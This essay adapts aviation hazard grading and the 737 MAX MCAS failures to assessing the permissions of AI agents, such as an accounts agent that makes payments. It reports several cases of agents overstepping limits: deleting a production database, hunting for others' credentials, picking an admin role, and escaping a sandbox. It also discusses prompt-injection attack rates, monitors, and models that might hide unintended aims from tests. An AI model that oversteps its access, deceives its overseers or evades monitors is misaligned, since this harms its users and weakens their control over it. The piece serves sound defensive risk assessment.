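5. They decide whether that combination of severity and difficulty is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and repeat the assessment.

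For deliberate attacks, engineers assess how difficult the attack is instead of how probable a failure is. *Aviation Cyber Security*, a blog from the security company Pen Test Partners, explains that they consider whether the attacker needs inside knowledge, whether the attack works at any time or only in certain phases of flight, and how much skill and special equipment it takes. They combine these factors into a protection score from 0 to 30.

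The difficulty of an attack can drop overnight if somebody publishes a new technique, unlike the wear rate of a pump. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to reassess their aircraft when unforeseen threats appear. Where necessary, it also wants testers to approach the system as an adversary would. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) has since replaced ED-202A and improves the guidance on assessing the impact of changes.

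Each protection can have a security assurance level from 0 to 3, which expresses confidence that it will withstand attack. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), from the US trade group Aerospace Industries Association, describes these levels as analogous to the software levels A to E. Aviation uses both scales, so software can have one level for its ordinary development and another for its security.

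Factories and power grids use a different scale, from the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems. The standards define four security levels that match countermeasures to the strength of the attacker, from level 1 for casual or accidental misuse to level 4 for skilled attackers with extensive resources. One part of a plant can have a different level for each of seven requirements. For example, it might need level 3 for checking who is logging in but only level 1 for confidentiality if it holds no secrets.

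### How often attacks on agents succeed

To score how difficult the accounts agent is to attack, the company would need to know how well its model resists prompt injection, but published attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the testers try.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with the original injections. When an attack failed, their software revised it using the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total. For five of the models, this table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

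| Model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, if the attacker wanted a false answer | After revision, if the attacker wanted the agent to change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

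GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the original injections, so a company that looked only at those would choose it, but revised attacks succeeded against it twice as often as against Sonnet 5. The last column is the most relevant to payments, and even Sonnet 5's 8% is about 800 times the level B target of one failure in 10,000.

A model may follow an injected instruction even if it can identify the page as an attack. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. A dedicated detector could block such pages before the agent reads them, but Chen and colleagues' detector also flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format. At those rates, the accounts office would have to check roughly three to 15 harmless invoices a day.

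Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested several newer models on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the usual fixed goals, attacks succeeded within three attempts in 1.5% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 2.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the goal was an incorrect result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 7.5% and 32.4%. An invoice fraudster may have such a goal, for example a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount.

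An attack's chance of success also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

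If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, because 1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 0.79. It took up to 200, which suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others. A company therefore can't calculate the risk from repeated attacks using the success rate of a single attempt, and has to test repeated attacks directly.

Models are improving. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But attackers can use better models too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that groups of cooperating AI agents could still find successful attacks on frontier models, and that highly capable models were especially good at finding them.

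For any permission with a high severity class, the company should therefore assume that a persistent attacker will eventually get the model to request a harmful call. The company needs evidence about what happens after that request.

### One severity class and two grades

An agent's permission could have two grades, as aircraft software can. The first would be the assurance level, from A to E, based on severity alone. The second would record how easily an attacker could influence the agent while it holds the permission. No published scheme appears to grade agents' tools this way, so this example for the payment tool is illustrative.

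| What the agent reads | Assurance level | Exposure to attack | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only orders entered by staff | B | Low, because an attacker needs a dishonest employee or a stolen staff account | A reviewer checks who can enter and change orders |
| Invoices from approved suppliers | B | Medium, because an attacker has to be a supplier or impersonate one | Testers try to defeat the agent and its guard with altered invoices |
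| Invoices and email from anyone | B | High, because anybody can try repeatedly | Testers revise their attacks after each failure, and the guard has to hold even when the model obeys them |

All three versions need 30,000 ordinary trials, because the agent can make expensive mistakes even when no one attacks it. If the company merged the two grades, it might put the first version at level C because attacks seem unlikely, and then test too little for accidents.

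Exposure can only add requirements here, so considering it is consistent with aviation's rule that a manufacturer can't reduce software development work by arguing that a failure is unlikely. Exposure is also easier to establish than an attack success rate, because the company can check who can write to a folder or email the agent. The grade needs updating whenever the agent gets a new source of text. If a developer lets the first version browse the web, its exposure goes from low to high even though the payment tool hasn't changed.

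A second grade means more work, and for many tools it would change nothing. If a tool can't do worse than level D harm, alone or combined with other tools, the company could reasonably skip the attack tests.

The additional tests measure how well the system resists particular testers and their methods, so they don't produce a failure rate that applies to every attacker. Even if testers make 1,000 attempts without success, a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first.

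### Access rules outside the model

The company can prevent some attacks without knowing how persuasive they are. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs must follow and can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* applies this to agents through a system called SEAgent, which uses the labels for impact, privacy and untrusted content described earlier.

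SEAgent records how information flows between tools, databases and agents. Before a call runs, it checks the path that led to the call against the administrator's rules, and can then allow the call, block it or ask the user. For example, if the accounts agent reads a stranger's email and then tries to change a supplier's bank details, a rule could block the change because untrusted text came before a high-impact action. Rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker, since the rule doesn't depend on what the email says.

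No attacks succeeded against SEAgent in tests on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. In separate tests on ordinary tasks, agents using SEAgent completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones, and in most settings it rarely blocked legitimate calls. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools.

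The attack result alone is weak evidence for SEAgent because both benchmarks use fixed attacks. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, such attacks had already stopped working on the frontier models of mid-2025, even without SEAgent. The better argument for SEAgent is that its rules work the same way however an attacker phrases the instructions. The rules depend on correct labels and on tools that behave as described, and *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier.

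Ideally, an access system would block every action that the user's request doesn't require. Nobody can list the required actions in advance for every request, so SEAgent's rules are an approximation. They work poorly for invoice payments, where the agent has to read an outsider's document and then send money. The rules can't block that sequence without stopping all payments, and if they allow it, an inflated invoice can get through too. The company therefore still needs the guard that checks payments against staff orders.

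### Models that pursue unwanted aims

SEAgent also assumes that an agent won't exceed its permissions unless an attacker prompts it to. Aviation's method similarly assumes that when a component such as a valve fails, the timing isn't deliberate. But a model with an aim that its developers didn't intend could behave well during tests and pursue that aim only when it expected no one to notice. Its 30,000 correct test payments would then be poor evidence of how it would handle real ones.

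There is some evidence that today's models behave in unwanted ways, but little that they act on hidden aims of their own. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and appeared to serve the user's task rather than an independent goal. In the same monitoring, Anthropic found no cases of the model deliberately underperforming or engaging in long-term strategic deception. During external testing, however, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low severity.

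These findings are reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but less so about a model that hides its aims well, because monitoring would also be least likely to catch that model.

A guard outside the model limits the damage even if no one knows why the model acted. A bank's transfer limit of €100,000 a day, for example, applies whether the model has made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or acted on an aim of its own. But a guard can't stop harm that looks like permitted work, such as subtly misleading messages to suppliers. A second language model might notice these messages, but it might let them through if similar training gave both models the same unwanted aim.

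The possibility of hidden aims also weakens the case for giving the model a lower level than its guard. SAE's rules allow that reduction only if the two fail independently, and a model that looks for gaps in the guard doesn't fail independently of it. To justify level D for the model, the company would have to show that the guard stops harmful payments even when the model is trying to get them through. Testers could check this by giving a capable model the same tools and information as the accounts agent, instructing it to defeat the guard, and allowing it unlimited attempts.

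## Human approval and wrongly assigned levels

The payment tool was assigned level B on the assumption that the clerk would notice a run of unnecessary payments within a week. If nobody noticed for 20 working days, the agent could pay out the entire €2 million. That could make the company insolvent, so the tool would belong at level A.

Aviation engineers make similar assumptions about pilots. On the 737 MAX, one such assumption led Boeing to grade a flight-control failure too low, and that failure later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

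### How Boeing graded the failure

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

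Boeing's hazard assessment included the failure that later occurred, in which MCAS wrongly moves the stabiliser as far as it can. Boeing graded this failure as major in normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would readily notice the movement and could hold the aircraft level, and that if the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure to switch off the stabiliser's motor.

This grade affected the design. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that Boeing hadn't rated the failure as hazardous enough to require a second sensor. If Boeing had graded it catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have prohibited this design. The sensors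 are also exposed, and the report cites at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged one on a US aircraft.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

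On 10 March 2019, the readings from the two sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX differed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently switched off the motor, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died.

### Credit for human action

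The FAA lets manufacturers count a crew's response toward safety, but not as a substitute for sound design. It lists crew procedures among 11 principles for making a design fail safely, and warns that any one principle is seldom adequate alone.

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots under unrealistic conditions. In its simulator tests, the stabiliser moved unexpectedly but nothing else went wrong. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots.

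The assumed reaction time was also doubtful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise the failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. In a little over nine seconds, MCAS could move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees that the final design allowed.

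The review found no studies to support the four-second figure. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted in internal documents that a typical response took about four seconds. No specific rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the slow response, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it never did.

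Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew followed a procedure. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and stop while the pilots still have enough control over the nose. Pilots also received more training, but the new design reduced the harm a slow response could do.

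The accounts office could make a similar change by having the bank block each day's payments until the clerk has signed off the previous day's list. If the clerk fell ill for a month, suppliers would wait for their money, but the agent couldn't empty the account. If the clerk also spotted every bad run of payments, the worst loss would be one day's limit of €100,000. That loss counts as major, so the payment tool could drop to level C. The company would need evidence that the clerk really reads the list.

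### What people miss when they approve tool calls

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

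A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

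Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But even people who caught three times as many of the dangerous commands would have missed more than half of them.

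Suppose the clerk had to approve each of the agent's 200 daily payments and was as attentive as these testers. The clerk would catch roughly 17% of the wrong payments among the first 50 and 5% among the other 150, or about 8% overall.

Frequent approval prompts also encourage people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, so in practice the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

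Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work for programming, where people can undo many mistakes, but interrupting the agent can't stop a payment that has already reached the supplier.

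Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second language model review the riskier tool calls. In the comparison with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that the testers had stopped.

The reviewer did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

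An automatic reviewer can at least leave people with fewer decisions. The coding company Cursor uses a similar system and reports that only about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted. In the accounts office, such a reviewer could approve payments that match staff orders and send the clerk only the others, perhaps ten a day. The clerk could see the invoice, the order and the supplier's record side by side, instead of a single question with an "approve" button.

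The company should then test the clerk as well as the agent. It could add wrong payments to the clerk's list without warning, including on days when suppliers keep phoning and the accounting software is slow. To show with 95% confidence that the clerk misses fewer than one in ten wrong payments, the company would need to plant about 30, and the clerk would have to catch them all.

The people who built the agent shouldn't run this test. Even when the FAA was retesting the 737 MAX after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

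### Regrading after a change

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did reconsider the hazard classification of MCAS. The NTSB notes that pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept the same classification. But Boeing still relied on its old assumptions about how pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed.

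An FAA spokesman later said that the change hadn't triggered an additional safety assessment because it didn't affect high-speed cruise, which the FAA considered the most critical phase of flight (AVweb, *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*). Both crashes happened within minutes of take-off.

Problems during testing should also have prompted a new assessment. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up far out of trim. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing decided that a faulty sensor reading didn't require a redesign, and that its minor adjustments to MCAS didn't require more flight tests.

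The limits on an agent can rise in a similar way. When the accounts office raised its daily bank limit, the worst possible loss in a week without a daily check rose from major to hazardous, although the model and the payment tool stayed the same.

No standard specifies when a company must regrade an agent's permissions. These triggers are a proposal:

| Change | What the assessor should check again | Example in the accounts office |
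|---|---|---|
| A higher limit | The worst possible loss | The bank allows €200,000 a day, so one bad day becomes hazardous |
| A new credential | Everything that the account can reach | The new bank login also covers the payroll account |
| A new tool | Combinations with the existing tools | A chat tool gives the agent another way to send out bank details |
| A new data source | Who can influence the agent | The agent starts reading an inbox that anyone can write to |
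| A new model | The test results, and what the agent could do with general-purpose tools | The model misreads invoices that the old one read correctly |
| A new office routine | The assumed human response | The clerk reviews payments on Fridays instead of every evening |

The assessor also has to look at components that haven't changed. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA's process covers the modified parts and any parts they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect them, so the process didn't cover them even though MCAS depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine parts that affect the change.

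Suppose the office has kept the same supplier list for years, and any employee can edit it. A wrong entry meant a returned envelope when people used the list only to address letters, but it can send money to a stranger once the agent uses the list to make payments. The assessor would miss this if they looked only at the new payment tool.

An agent can also expand its own access during a task. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a service runs on. Deleting a test copy would normally have been minor, so a database tool's criticality level depends on which databases the agent can access.

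Anthropic has published several examples from its internal incident log. In one, an agent tried to change a production database. In another, an agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials, which might have belonged to different tasks.

Auto mode stopped a similar escalation inside Anthropic. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Anthropic says the reviewer blocked the action because of this mismatch.

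No manager had decided to expand these agents' permissions, so a rule that requires regrading after an approved change wouldn't have applied. The company has to keep unneeded credentials out of the agent's reach, and it should reassess the agent whenever the logs show it trying to use one. A blocked attempt is still useful evidence, because the assessor may have assumed that the agent would never try.

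### Who should assign the level

An agent's developers benefit from assigning a tool a low criticality level, which spares them thousands of test tasks and an independent review. They might therefore assign too low a level without intending to deceive anyone, because they expect the tool to work.

Boeing had a similar incentive. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that the description was technically accurate, but argues that it obscured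 how new MCAS was on a commercial aircraft.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It initially kept the right to approve the stabiliser's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but gave that right to Boeing that December.

The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. The FAA didn't focus on MCAS because Boeing didn't identify it as one, according to the inspector general's report as quoted by The Columbian. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that government flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. FAA engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash.

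Most aviation authorities use delegation because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doesn't object to this, but it says the regulator needs enough knowledge and staff to oversee the work. It also reports signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that these employees were adequately independent.

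The review recommended that manufacturers have a safety team separate from the design organisation, with enough authority to influence the design. When the FAA later assessed Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX, it also appointed a board of experts who had not been involved in the original certification.

For an office agent, the developers could draft the hazard assessment, because they know the tools best. Someone who neither built the agent nor benefits from its launch should then set the levels. In a mid-sized company, this could be an internal auditor who reports to the directors. A small company might have to pay an outside assessor, at least for tools that could reach level B.

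Independence won't help if the auditor sees only what the developers consider important. The auditor needs the full list of permissions and limits, every change since the last assessment and the results of failed tests, including any equivalent of Boeing's ten-second response. The auditor should also check a sample of the tools graded D and E, because checking only those graded A or B would miss a dangerous tool that the developers had graded D.

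A language model could do some of this work cheaply, and it wouldn't lose a bonus if a launch were delayed. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm). Calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls that traded cryptocurrency without supervision averaged only 2.2.

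Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. If they were simulated, the low score is reasonable, but if an agent was trading somebody's savings, the score is probably far too low. A company grading its own tools could tell the model which accounts are real and how much money they hold. The company would still need to check the grades, since language models that graded tools in earlier studies often disagreed with a person. A model's answers can also vary between assessments, and Cursor found that its reviewing model sometimes reached different verdicts on the same action.

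The developers' wording could sway a grading model, much as Boeing's description of MCAS helped the system avoid scrutiny. Anthropic's auto mode guards against a similar problem by showing its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. A company could likewise give the grading model a tool's credentials, limits and connections, and leave out the developers' claim that payments are just an extension of invoice reading.

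The company could also let the model raise a level provisionally but never lower one. The agent might then lose a tool for a day while the auditor looked into an unnecessary raise, but the auditor's level would still apply if the model missed a dangerous tool. The company could run the model every night to compare the agent's current permissions with those the auditor last graded, and have ordinary software suspend any permission that had grown since.
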